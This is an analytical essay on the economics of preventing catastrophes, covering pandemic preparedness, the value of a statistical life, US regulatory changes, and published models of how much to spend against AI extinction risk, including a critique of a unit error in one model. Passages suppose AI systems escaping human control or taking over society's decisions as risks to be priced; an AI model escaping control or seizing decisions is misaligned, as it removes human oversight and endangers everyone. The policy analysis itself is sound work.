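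The same administration took the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. The WHO's other members had adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they settle the annex, which they now aim to do in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

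In a draft declaration of July 2026, members of the United Nations (2026) called the world "still insufficiently prepared". WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026) reported that two months later leaders renewed their commitment and stressed the need for sustained investment. An independent panel, quoted in International Health Policies' *IHP news 905* (2026), argued that a health emergency is "a sign of failure" and found that countries had neglected mpox, a known and preventable disease, until it became an international emergency.

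### Whether prepared countries did better

These calculations assume that preparedness works. Covid was a test of this assumption, because in 2019 the Global Health Security Index had scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both then suffered heavy losses.

In 2022 a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and one another. But a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, found fewer excess deaths in countries with higher preparedness scores. Several of its researchers had helped to create the preparedness index it used.

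The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. The *Lancet* study used modeled infections and fatality rates. Ledesma and colleagues counted deaths above the normal level, including those officials never attributed to Covid, and compared them with what each country's age structure would predict. Both adjustments make the index look more accurate, because well-prepared countries tend to be rich, with older and more vulnerable populations and more complete death records, so raw counts make them look worse than they were.

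Neither study shows how much difference extra spending makes. The index measured laboratories, plans and legal powers, but a government could have all of these and still act late. The Pandemic Fund's results are closer to a measure of effectiveness, though only for small outbreaks. Of 31 outbreaks its projects tracked, 52% met a target of detection within seven days, notification within one more day and a response within another seven days, up from 14% in the previous report. These figures come from a subset of the fund's own projects and have no comparison group.

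### What carries over to AI

Some spending on pandemic preparedness would reduce AI risk directly. Standing vaccine capacity would be useful against a virus designed with an AI system's help, although a skilled attacker might choose one that existing vaccine methods handle badly. Faster outbreak detection would help against either kind of virus.

The break-even calculation also applies to AI because it doesn't require an estimate of how much a program will achieve. Building vaccine factories or training people to test AI systems can take years, and waiting for an emergency makes the work slower and more expensive. Governments did not commit lasting budgets to preventing another pandemic even after Covid cost $16 trillion, so they will probably be less willing to fund the prevention of a catastrophe that has never happened.

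Willingness-to-pay figures for Covid need adjusting before anyone applies them to AI. People who died of Covid lost 14.5 years of life on average, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe that killed people of all ages would lose around 40. Under Hall and colleagues' first formula, avoiding the same chance of death would then be worth nearly three times as much.

The remedies for AI risks are also less certain. Vaccines have a long record of preventing disease, and Glennerster and colleagues could get factory costs from industry sources. No method has a comparable record of preventing an AI system from escaping human control. After a pandemic, survivors can study what failed and prepare better, but a permanent loss of control would leave no second attempt. However, AI developers can delay or redesign the system that creates the danger, which is not possible with a natural pathogen.

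The biggest difference between pandemics and AI catastrophes is how well their probabilities are known. Hundreds of epidemics have left records, which give a rough frequency for pandemics but don't cover the most extreme cases. When Glennerster and colleagues removed their cap on severity and extended the curve to human extinction, the expected yearly loss doubled from $712 billion to about $1.5 trillion. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so estimates of its probability rest on argument and judgment. The case for the vaccine program holds even if the estimated frequency of pandemics is off by a factor of 20. The AI probabilities that Jones and Gan use differ by more than that, though they are for different outcomes, and some skeptics would put the risk far below either.

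## How governments value small reductions in the risk of death

Economists know much more about what people will pay for safety than about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Most of the evidence on willingness to pay comes from small risks that people face separately, such as a fall from a roof or a car crash. Governments use this evidence to set the value of a statistical life (VSL). Using the same figure for an AI catastrophe assumes that it still holds when everyone faces the risk together and the risk may be a hundred times larger.

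### Extra pay for dangerous jobs

Suppose two factory jobs are alike, except that one kills an extra 1 in every 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Each year, 10,000 workers in the riskier job together earn an extra $10 million, and on average one more of them dies. That gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. This figure is the total that 10,000 workers accepted for a slightly higher risk each, not an amount for which any one of them agreed to die.

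Real jobs differ in many ways besides risk, so economists collect data on thousands of workers and relate each person's wage to the death rate in that line of work, controlling for factors such as education and experience. The VSL is the extra pay per worker associated with one more death per 10,000 workers, multiplied by 10,000.

Several things can bias the result. Dangerous jobs also injure more people, so a study that ignores injuries will attribute all of the extra pay to the risk of death and overestimate the VSL. The estimate will be too low for the general public if workers underestimate the danger, or if the people who take such jobs mind danger less than most.

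The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, published the largest review of this research, *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, which covers 277 studies from 49 countries. In the chapter *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, the OECD checks whether wage studies control for injuries, use a full US census of deaths at work, and correct for errors in the measured death rate.

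Publication bias can also make the average published estimate too high, because a study that finds lower pay in more dangerous jobs looks like a mistake and may never be published. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* draws on reviews that correct for this bias and uses a value of $9.6 million for the United States.

### Asking people directly

Researchers can instead use surveys, in which they describe a product or program that would make people safer and ask whether they would buy it at a given price. If people would pay $500 on average to lower their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the VSL is $5 million. Surveys can include retired people and cover dangers that wages don't reflect. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and many find small probabilities hard to grasp.

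In theory, people should pay about twice as much to avoid twice as large a risk, as long as both risks are small, but many pay only a little more. Suppose the respondents who offered $500 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 would offer $600 for 2 in 10,000. The VSL then falls from $5 million to $3 million just because the researchers asked about a bigger reduction. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Environment, Health and Transport Policies*, the OECD's 2012 review of about 900 survey estimates, found that the size of the reduction and income had the strongest influence on the VSL. Good surveys therefore include a scope test, which checks whether people offer more for larger reductions.

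Survey answers can also change greatly over time. When researchers repeated a survey in China after 11 years, the VSL had risen 25-fold. Rising incomes could explain that only if each 1% of income growth raised the VSL by about 3%, but the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* finds that the usual effect is close to 1%. The same chapter finds that surveys asking for a direct payment give values roughly $2 million to $2.5 million lower than those from wage studies, although this gap is no longer statistically clear after accounting for the type of risk.

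### The official figures

The US Department of Transportation uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million for 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated in March 2026). The OECD recommends much lower values in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*.

| Where the figure applies | VSL |
|---|---|
| US transport department, for 2025 | $14.2 million |
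| OECD's figure for the United States, in 2022 dollars | $8.5 million |
| OECD's figure for the European Union | $8.4 million |
| OECD's figure for its member countries | $7.1 million |
| OECD's figure for the whole world | $2.7 million |
| OECD's figure for low- and middle-income countries | about $1 million |

The US department also publishes a range, which for 2021 ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million around a central value of $11.8 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* If the proportions stayed the same, the range for 2025 would be about $8.4 million to $20 million.

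Inflation explains only part of the gap between the two US figures, because the department's value for 2022 was $12.5 million. The department chose $9.1 million for 2012 in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) and has since raised it each year in line with prices and incomes. The OECD used only studies published since 2009 and found that more recent data tend to give lower values, even after allowing for income and method. The department's yearly increases may therefore have raised its figure above what newer research supports.

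Britain's transport department uses a value of about £2 million per death prevented, roughly a fifth of the US figure. The UK Treasury's guidance gives a value for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning a year in full health, but not for a whole life. According to the OECD, official values in the United States and Canada are higher than European ones even after adjusting for income. One reason is that US agencies have based theirs mainly on wage data, while European governments have relied mainly on surveys.

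Official values also depend on the age of the evidence behind them. As of 2024, Canada's official value of C$8 million came from research published before 2004, while a newer review suggested C$13 million. New Zealand's transport agency raised its value from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million in a single update, although New Zealanders' attitudes to risk had not changed that much in a year. A low official value may therefore only mean that a government hasn't updated it recently.

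### What US agencies do in 2026

The White House budget office's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The office revised the 2003 version in November 2023, and the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump's January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed the office to reinstate the 2003 version, which it did the next month. The VSL remains in the guidance because the 2003 version also endorses it.

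Trump's order also capped the total cost of new regulations, regardless of their benefits. For fiscal 2025, that total had to be well below zero after counting the savings from repeals, and agencies had to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for every new one. A cap like this can block a rule that would save lives at a reasonable cost. The order exempts national security rules, which might include some on AI.

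The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in January 2026. In its analysis of pollution limits for gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it had enough confidence in its models. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". The agency still estimated the costs to industry in dollars, and found that the turbine rule would save operators a net $34 million to $87 million over eight years.

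Cuts in these two pollutants have provided most of the measured benefits of federal regulation for decades, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. When EPA tightened the particle standard in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 deaths in 2032, with net benefits of up to $46 billion. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's use of the VSL, told the Associated Press that valuing expected lives saved at zero was "unprecedented" (via Newsday).

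The critics have the stronger case. Resources for the Future points out that EPA had published ranges for its health benefits for decades. Costs are uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis gives cost uncertainty only a few lines. An agency that is unsure of a benefit can report a wide range. If it reports nothing, anyone comparing costs with benefits is likely to count the benefit as zero. Economists outside the agency still make such estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the air-quality and health cost of repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

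EPA's decision covers only two pollutants, and the transport department still values lives as before. But if a regulator applied the same reasoning to AI, it would put no money value on preventing a catastrophe, because the chance of one is much harder to model than deaths from air pollution. Congress could still fund safety research, since Circular A-4 covers regulations, not budgets.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100

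VSL studies usually examine changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. If people would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size, scaling up proportionally implies they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. Jones notes that this is more than a year's output per person. For a 10% risk, the amount would be $1 million, which most people could never pay.

Hall and colleagues used a correction that allows for this limit, *a*/(1 + *a*), in their work on Covid. The table applies it to someone who consumes $86,000 a year, has a VSL of $10 million for small risks and must pay the whole sum out of one year's consumption.

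| Risk removed | Payment by simple multiplication | Payment after the correction | VSL this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $990 | $9.9 million |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,000 | $9.0 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | $46,000 | $4.6 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $79,000 | $0.8 million |

For a 1% risk, the correction cuts the VSL by more than half, but the effect depends heavily on the timing of payment. If the same person could spread the payment for removing the risk over ten years, the corrected amount would be about $9,000 a year, or $90,000 in total, close to the original $100,000.

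Shulman and Thornley consider a set of programs that would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. An average American's risk of death would fall by about 1 in 1,800 over the decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year. That is smaller than the changes in most studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL), so the standard VSL needs little adjustment for the size of the risk reduction. It needs a large adjustment only when a program would remove a percentage point or more of risk and people have to pay for it quickly.

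A very high risk of death instead lowers the value of money. Someone who will probably die soon has little use for savings, and so will pay more to reduce the risk. For a person with no heirs, a 1% chance of death raises willingness to pay by only about 1%, but a 50% chance doubles it. This would matter if the chance of catastrophe were close to the 75% in Gan's main scenario.

### Who would die, and who would be left

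A catastrophe would kill people of all ages. The OECD advises against adjusting the value of a statistical life (VSL) for age because the evidence is weak and the practice is controversial. The alternative is to count the years of life lost. Based on Shulman and Thornley's population figures, Americans would lose an average of about 44 years each if a catastrophe killed them all.

The result depends on the dollar value placed on each year. US health researchers often use $50,000 per QALY, which comes to $2.2 million for 44 years. Shulman and Thornley object that this threshold has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation or incomes since the mid-1990s. Updating it gives more than $100,000 per QALY, or at least $4.4 million per life. The Institute for Progress used $500,000 per QALY for Covid, which gives $22 million. This tenfold range is wider than the transport department's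 range for the VSL, so counting years does not make the estimate more certain.

Income matters even more when the victims live all over the world. The OECD recommends scaling the VSL in proportion to a country's income per person. Lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives in expectation, worth about $22 trillion at the OECD's world average and $114 trillion at the US transport department's figure. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) note in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that there is less evidence on how people in poorer countries value safety. The OECD suggests testing a steeper adjustment for these countries. For a country with a quarter of the average income in its group, this would cut the VSL from about $250,000 to $125,000.

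Many people object to valuing a poor person's life at less than a rich person's. The lower figure is a reasonable guide when poor people are spending their own money, but it makes less sense when a rich country is deciding how much to reduce a danger that its companies create for everyone. The OECD accepts that a single value may suit some policies that affect several countries. A government that counts only its own citizens can avoid the problem.

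The VSL is also based on risks that leave other people alive. Workers who take a dangerous job know that if they die, their families will live on and can keep the extra pay. In an extinction, their families would die too and the money would be useless. Most parents would pay something extra to keep their children from dying with them. Adding up everyone's VSL counts each family member's own life but leaves out what they would pay to protect one another. However, an extinction would leave no survivors to bear the kind of economic damage that made up part of Covid's cost.

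Shulman and Thornley argue for a higher VSL because death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would be especially unpleasant. They point out that the EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended higher values for cancer than for accidents. The OECD also found higher values for cancer, but no clear difference for disasters such as nuclear accidents and house fires. Its estimates for these disasters ranged from $2 million below the value for job risks to $2 million above it, depending on the model, with wide margins of error.

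That evidence only partly settles whether people would pay more to prevent 1,000 deaths in one event than 1,000 separate deaths. The OECD compared values for different causes of death, but a person's own risk can be the same whether or not others would die at the same moment, so the comparison could miss a real premium for disasters that kill many people at once. Until there is better evidence, the ordinary VSL is a sensible starting point, and an analyst who adds a premium for catastrophes should also show the result without it.

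### What people would pay to avoid extinction

Polls about extinction often measure which dangers people have in mind, which is weak evidence of what they would pay to reduce them. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, describes a poll in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. Because the question was open-ended, these figures measure how many people think of AI unprompted. Respondents might be willing or unwilling to pay for AI safety whether or not they named AI.

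A survey could ask people directly what they would pay, but the answers would be hard to use because people are insensitive to the size of the risk reduction. If respondents say they would pay $200 in extra tax for a program that lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, the implied VSL is $40,000. If they would also pay $200 to lower it from 1% to 0.9%, the VSL is $200,000, and if they would pay the same for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, it is $2 million. The $200 may be what people think is a fair contribution to a good cause, whatever the program achieves.

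Such a survey would therefore tend to give a very low VSL, which would be only weak evidence that people care little about extinction. Researchers could ask different groups about reductions of different sizes and see whether the payments rise, though they shouldn't expect payments to rise in proportion. In the table above, a perfectly consistent person who has to pay within a year offers only about five times as much to remove a 1% risk as to remove a 0.1% risk.

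## Calculations of how much to spend against AI catastrophe

Three calculations combine a value for lives with a probability of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley check whether one package of measures is worth its price. Jones calculates what share of GDP it would be best to spend. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) estimates how much people would give up to eliminate the risk. The answers range from about 0.1% of GDP a year to nearly all consumption, and most of the gap comes from a few assumptions about effectiveness and units.

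### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next century, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give a risk of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in one. The average American's risk of dying this way within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

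They then list measures the US government could take and add up the costs for a decade.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's biodefense plan, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to detect new pathogens in water and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| Steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
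| A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round this up to "less than $400 billion", or about 0.13% of US GDP a year. Biology accounts for 94% of the itemized cost and AI for 3%.

They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, so the benefit is

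0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 expected American lives.

At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

Most of these choices are deliberately cautious. The 7% discount rate is the highest that US agencies were told to use, and the calculation puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. It also ignores foreign lives and smaller disasters. With a central value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

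However, both the 0.1 and 0.5 figures are judgments. To support the lower one, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds, each consistent with what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the claim without adding evidence for it. On their cautious inputs, the package breaks even at 0.062 percentage points, or about one world in 1,600, so the 0.1 estimate leaves a fairly thin margin.

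The result is also weak evidence for spending on AI, because the biological measures could account for all the benefit. Shulman and Thornley argue that those measures would pay for themselves just by preventing pandemics as bad as Covid. Tested separately on the same cautious inputs, $10 billion for AI breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000, about 0.15% of the risk that Ord's figure implies for AI over a decade. That is a low threshold, but the calculation doesn't show that AI safety work meets it, or that a second $10 billion would do as well as the first.

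### Whether future generations have to count

Shulman and Thornley wrote partly in response to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a much higher priority. A well-known longtermist argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments can justify the spending without this argument. They calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025. Their share of the $646 billion is $517 billion, which alone exceeds the cost of the package.

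Shulman and Thornley also object that if extinction is as overwhelmingly bad as longtermists argue, a government should impose heavy burdens on living people for even minuscule reductions in the risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents never leave, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky research. Voters would throw out any government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would survive elections and reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would add measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges, only where citizens are willing to pay for them.

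Ord disagreed that longtermism must demand too much of the present generation. Many people think that everyone matters equally wherever they live, yet few conclude that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices from its citizens to help foreigners. Similarly, someone can care equally about people in all periods and still accept limits on what the present generation owes. Ord added that extinction can seem especially bad for reasons unrelated to the size of the future population, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. He proposed raising world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

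Thornley replied that they had meant only the argument from overwhelming loss, and that a government can't use the gentler versions to decide when to stop spending. Those versions give no figure for how much $1 billion must reduce the risk to be worth spending. Ord is right that concern for future people can have limits, but Thornley's point matters more for setting a budget, because a treasury needs to know the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the expense. It can calculate that from the value of a statistical life (VSL).

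### Jones's model

Jones imagines one person who stands for the whole population and decides how much income to spend on safety, *x*, and how much to consume, *c*. After a period of about ten years, humanity either goes extinct, with probability *δ*(*x*), or survives to enjoy the rest of its life, which has value *V*. The best budget satisfies a first-order condition, the equation that holds when a little more or less spending would make no difference:

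*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in extinction risk from one more dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the value of the life it protects, discounted to the present by *β*. Under the same rule, the imaginary town should stop after its second installment.

Jones also writes the condition in terms of *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

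*s*/(1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for the elasticity, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. The value of life is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023, which is about 180. The product of the three inputs is 1.8%. These inputs are only illustrative. In slides from July 2025, Jones used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, which also give 1.8%.

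A more exact answer requires a curve for how risk falls as spending rises. Jones uses

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*ax*),

where *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that spending could remove, and *a* sets how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, *δ*₀ is 1% and *φ* is a half, so half a percentage point is mitigable. One year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable part, a second year's GDP half of what remained, and so on. After spending *n* years' worth of GDP, the risk is

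0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^*n*.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Jones lowers the $10 million to $7.5 million because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. Discounted at about 1% a year, the $7.5 million is worth roughly 120 years of consumption. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

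With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best budget, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
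| Spending could remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| VSL is $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

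The best budget is again largest for moderately effective remedies. It is zero if effectiveness, the removable share of the risk or the initial risk is small enough. For example, it is zero when the removable share is one fifth of its baseline value, or when the initial risk is 0.1%.

Finally, Jones drew the inputs at random from the ranges above, 10 million times. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so fewer than 2% of the runs fell in between. When people also valued a future generation, the average rose to 18.4%, and when the initial risk could be as high as 10%, it rose to 20.7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 33.1% is not the probability that spending nothing is right.

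### A mismatch of units

The baseline result fails a simple check. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and in the model it removes 0.25 percentage points of extinction risk. At a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth

0.25% × $10 million = $25,000 per person,

or 29 cents for each dollar spent. Yet the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person, for a reduction of a third of a point worth $33,000. Jones's own explanation of the model values removing *all* of the mitigable risk at 60% of one year's GDP.

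The cause seems to be that the March 2025 version measures spending and the value of life in different units. Spending is a share of income over the whole ten-year period, so a footnote treats one year's GDP as a tenth of the period's total. But the value of life is still measured in years of consumption, as 180, when it should be 18 in ten-year units.

After that change, the first dollar of safety spending returns only about 42 cents, and the best budget at the baseline is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and a budget of 15.8% requires a risk of 10%. In the table of changes, the last budget, where people value a future generation, falls from 29.5% to about 5%, and all the others fall to zero. Over the ranges used in the simulations, zero is the best budget in roughly 85% of cases instead of 33%. The rough estimate of 1.8% falls to about 0.2%.

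Reading the 15.8% as a share of a single year's GDP would also make the equations consistent. Spread over the decade, it would be about 1.6% a year. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed seems to read it this way in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides misdated 2023, which gives the baseline outlay as 16% of $86,000. But a year's GDP would then have to remove 99.9% of the mitigable risk, while Jones's stated assumption is 50%. Jones's slides from August 2025 confirm the weaker assumption, with a year's GDP lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

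Those slides and Gilson's January 2026 article repeat the original simulation results without a correction. The abstract of the version published as a book chapter, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. Neither Lashkari's comments nor a published discussion by the economist Judith Chevalier mentions the problem. The conclusion doesn't follow from the model unless Jones meant spending to be far more effective than the stated inputs imply.

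Two kinds of evidence could restore it. One is evidence that the probability of catastrophe is higher. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At 5%, the model with consistent units gives a budget of 8.3% of GDP. Lashkari asks whether a planner who distrusts any single probability should prepare for the worst plausible one, which would also raise the budget.

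The other is that the first dollars may reduce risk much more than Jones's curve implies. In Jones's baseline, $1 billion out of the first year's GDP lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 12 million on average. With 340 million Americans and a VSL of $10 million, it would have to lower the risk by one in 3.4 million to break even. Shulman and Thornley assume that $1 billion of their package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by one in 400,000, about 30 times the effect in Jones's baseline. That difference, more than the value placed on life, is why their package passes and Jones's baseline fails.

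Jones's curve describes spending on the scale of the whole economy and includes no cheap first steps. The result of zero spending is therefore a strong argument against spending 15.8% of GDP on a 1% risk, but a weak one against spending a few billion dollars on the most promising work. In the August slides, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. Over ten years that would total $1 trillion, and it would break even if it lowered the extinction risk by 0.03 percentage points. The baseline curve gives a reduction of about 0.01 points.

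### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's case for significant investment but questions the value Jones puts on preventing extinction, which is the sum of everyone's individual value of a statistical life (VSL). Spending on asteroid defense shows what a government has actually paid to reduce a similar risk, since a large asteroid could also kill everyone.

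The United States has spent $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids, by Chevalier's generous estimate. A rough guess is that this halved the risk, lowering the chance of an impact that destroys the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation among 340 million people, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. At $0.75 million per life, Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth about $69 billion, far less than its cost.

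The low figure is better evidence about governments than about what people want. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defense should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought the agency shouldn't do it. Chevalier suggests that voters find it hard to judge whether a government spends enough on a very unlikely disaster, and that each country leaves the others to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

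Both problems could be worse for AI than for asteroids. The risk is harder to estimate, and a country that ignores AI safety might gain an economic lead, whereas no country profits from an asteroid. If the United States slowed its own AI development, other countries might speed up theirs and cancel some of the benefit.

### Paying to remove the risk completely

Growiec and Prettner consider AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over society's main decisions. Growth then rises from 1.75% a year to between 5% and 40%, and humanity either prospers indefinitely or dies out, immediately or decades later. They calculate the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to be certain that humanity prospers.

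Their most quoted result is that people would give up at least 10% of consumption to remove a low risk of extinction, made up of a 1% chance at the takeover and, if humanity survives that, a 1% chance 50 years later. The smallest figure in their results is 12%, with 5% growth and a 5% discount rate. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate it is 25%, and in the most extreme case it is 98%.

When the only danger is immediate extinction, with probability *p*, their formula reduces to

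share given up = 1 − e^(−*p*(*v* + *g*/*ρ*)),

where *v* is the value of a year of life today, measured in years of consumption, *g* is the growth rate under AI and *ρ* is the discount rate. Their figures imply that *v* is about 10.8. For a 10% risk, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the exponent is 10% × (10.8 + 10), or 2.08, and people would give up 87.5% of consumption.

The formula has no term for how effective the spending is, so it gives the most that people would pay for a perfect remedy, which is a ceiling on the budget. When the risk is small, a program that removed a tenth of it would be worth roughly a tenth as much. The amount also depends heavily on growth, through the term *g*/*ρ*. Growiec and Prettner use logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare however rich people already are, and decades of rapid growth make survival more and more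 valuable.

The high figures also come from the value of *v*. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence level at which life has no value. Their numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would be $1 a year if consumption is in dollars. Setting *v* to 6, as Hall and colleagues did for Covid, lowers the smallest result from 12% to about 7.5%.

The assumed risk is also higher than it looks. Growiec and Prettner link the two 1% probabilities to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a well-known skeptic of AI doom, but these probabilities apply only after AI has taken over. Their own illustration of LeCun's view puts the chance of a takeover at 0.5%, which makes the overall risk of doom about 0.01%. At that level of risk, the same method reduces the 12% payment to less than 0.1% of consumption. Someone who agrees with LeCun therefore has no reason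 to accept the 10%, though even 0.05% of US consumption would be roughly $10 billion a year.

### What slowing AI would cost

Safety research costs money, and slowing AI down also delays any good it would do. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth accepting for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year.

The extinction risk people would accept depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, they would accept a 33% risk. If the value falls faster, as most evidence on attitudes to risk suggests, they would accept at most 2%, because rich people would gain little from consuming more and would rather live longer.

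Lashkari's summary of a version in which the danger lasts as long as people use the AI gives a simple rule. Using it is worthwhile as long as

growth rate / yearly extinction risk > *v*.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the left side is 10, and *v* starts at about 6, so people should go ahead at first. But *v* rises with income, and they should stop once it reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, that happens after consumption has grown about 55-fold. If the value of an extra dollar is instead inversely proportional to the square of consumption, as in Jones's spending model, it happens after consumption has grown by only 57%.

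Growiec and Prettner find much less tolerance for risk. In their preferred case, people would accept AI that raises growth to 30% only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Much of this low tolerance again comes from the subsistence level. The subsistence level and their higher risk aversion together make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, about 70 times the figure from Hall and colleagues. The 0.28% limit is therefore far too strict for anyone who accepts the standard VSL.

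The extinction risk people would accept depends more on AI's health benefits than on economic growth. Jones finds that even quite risk-averse people would accept a 25% chance of extinction if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates. People who care only about their own survival would weigh their total risk of dying, whether from AI or from diseases such as cancer.

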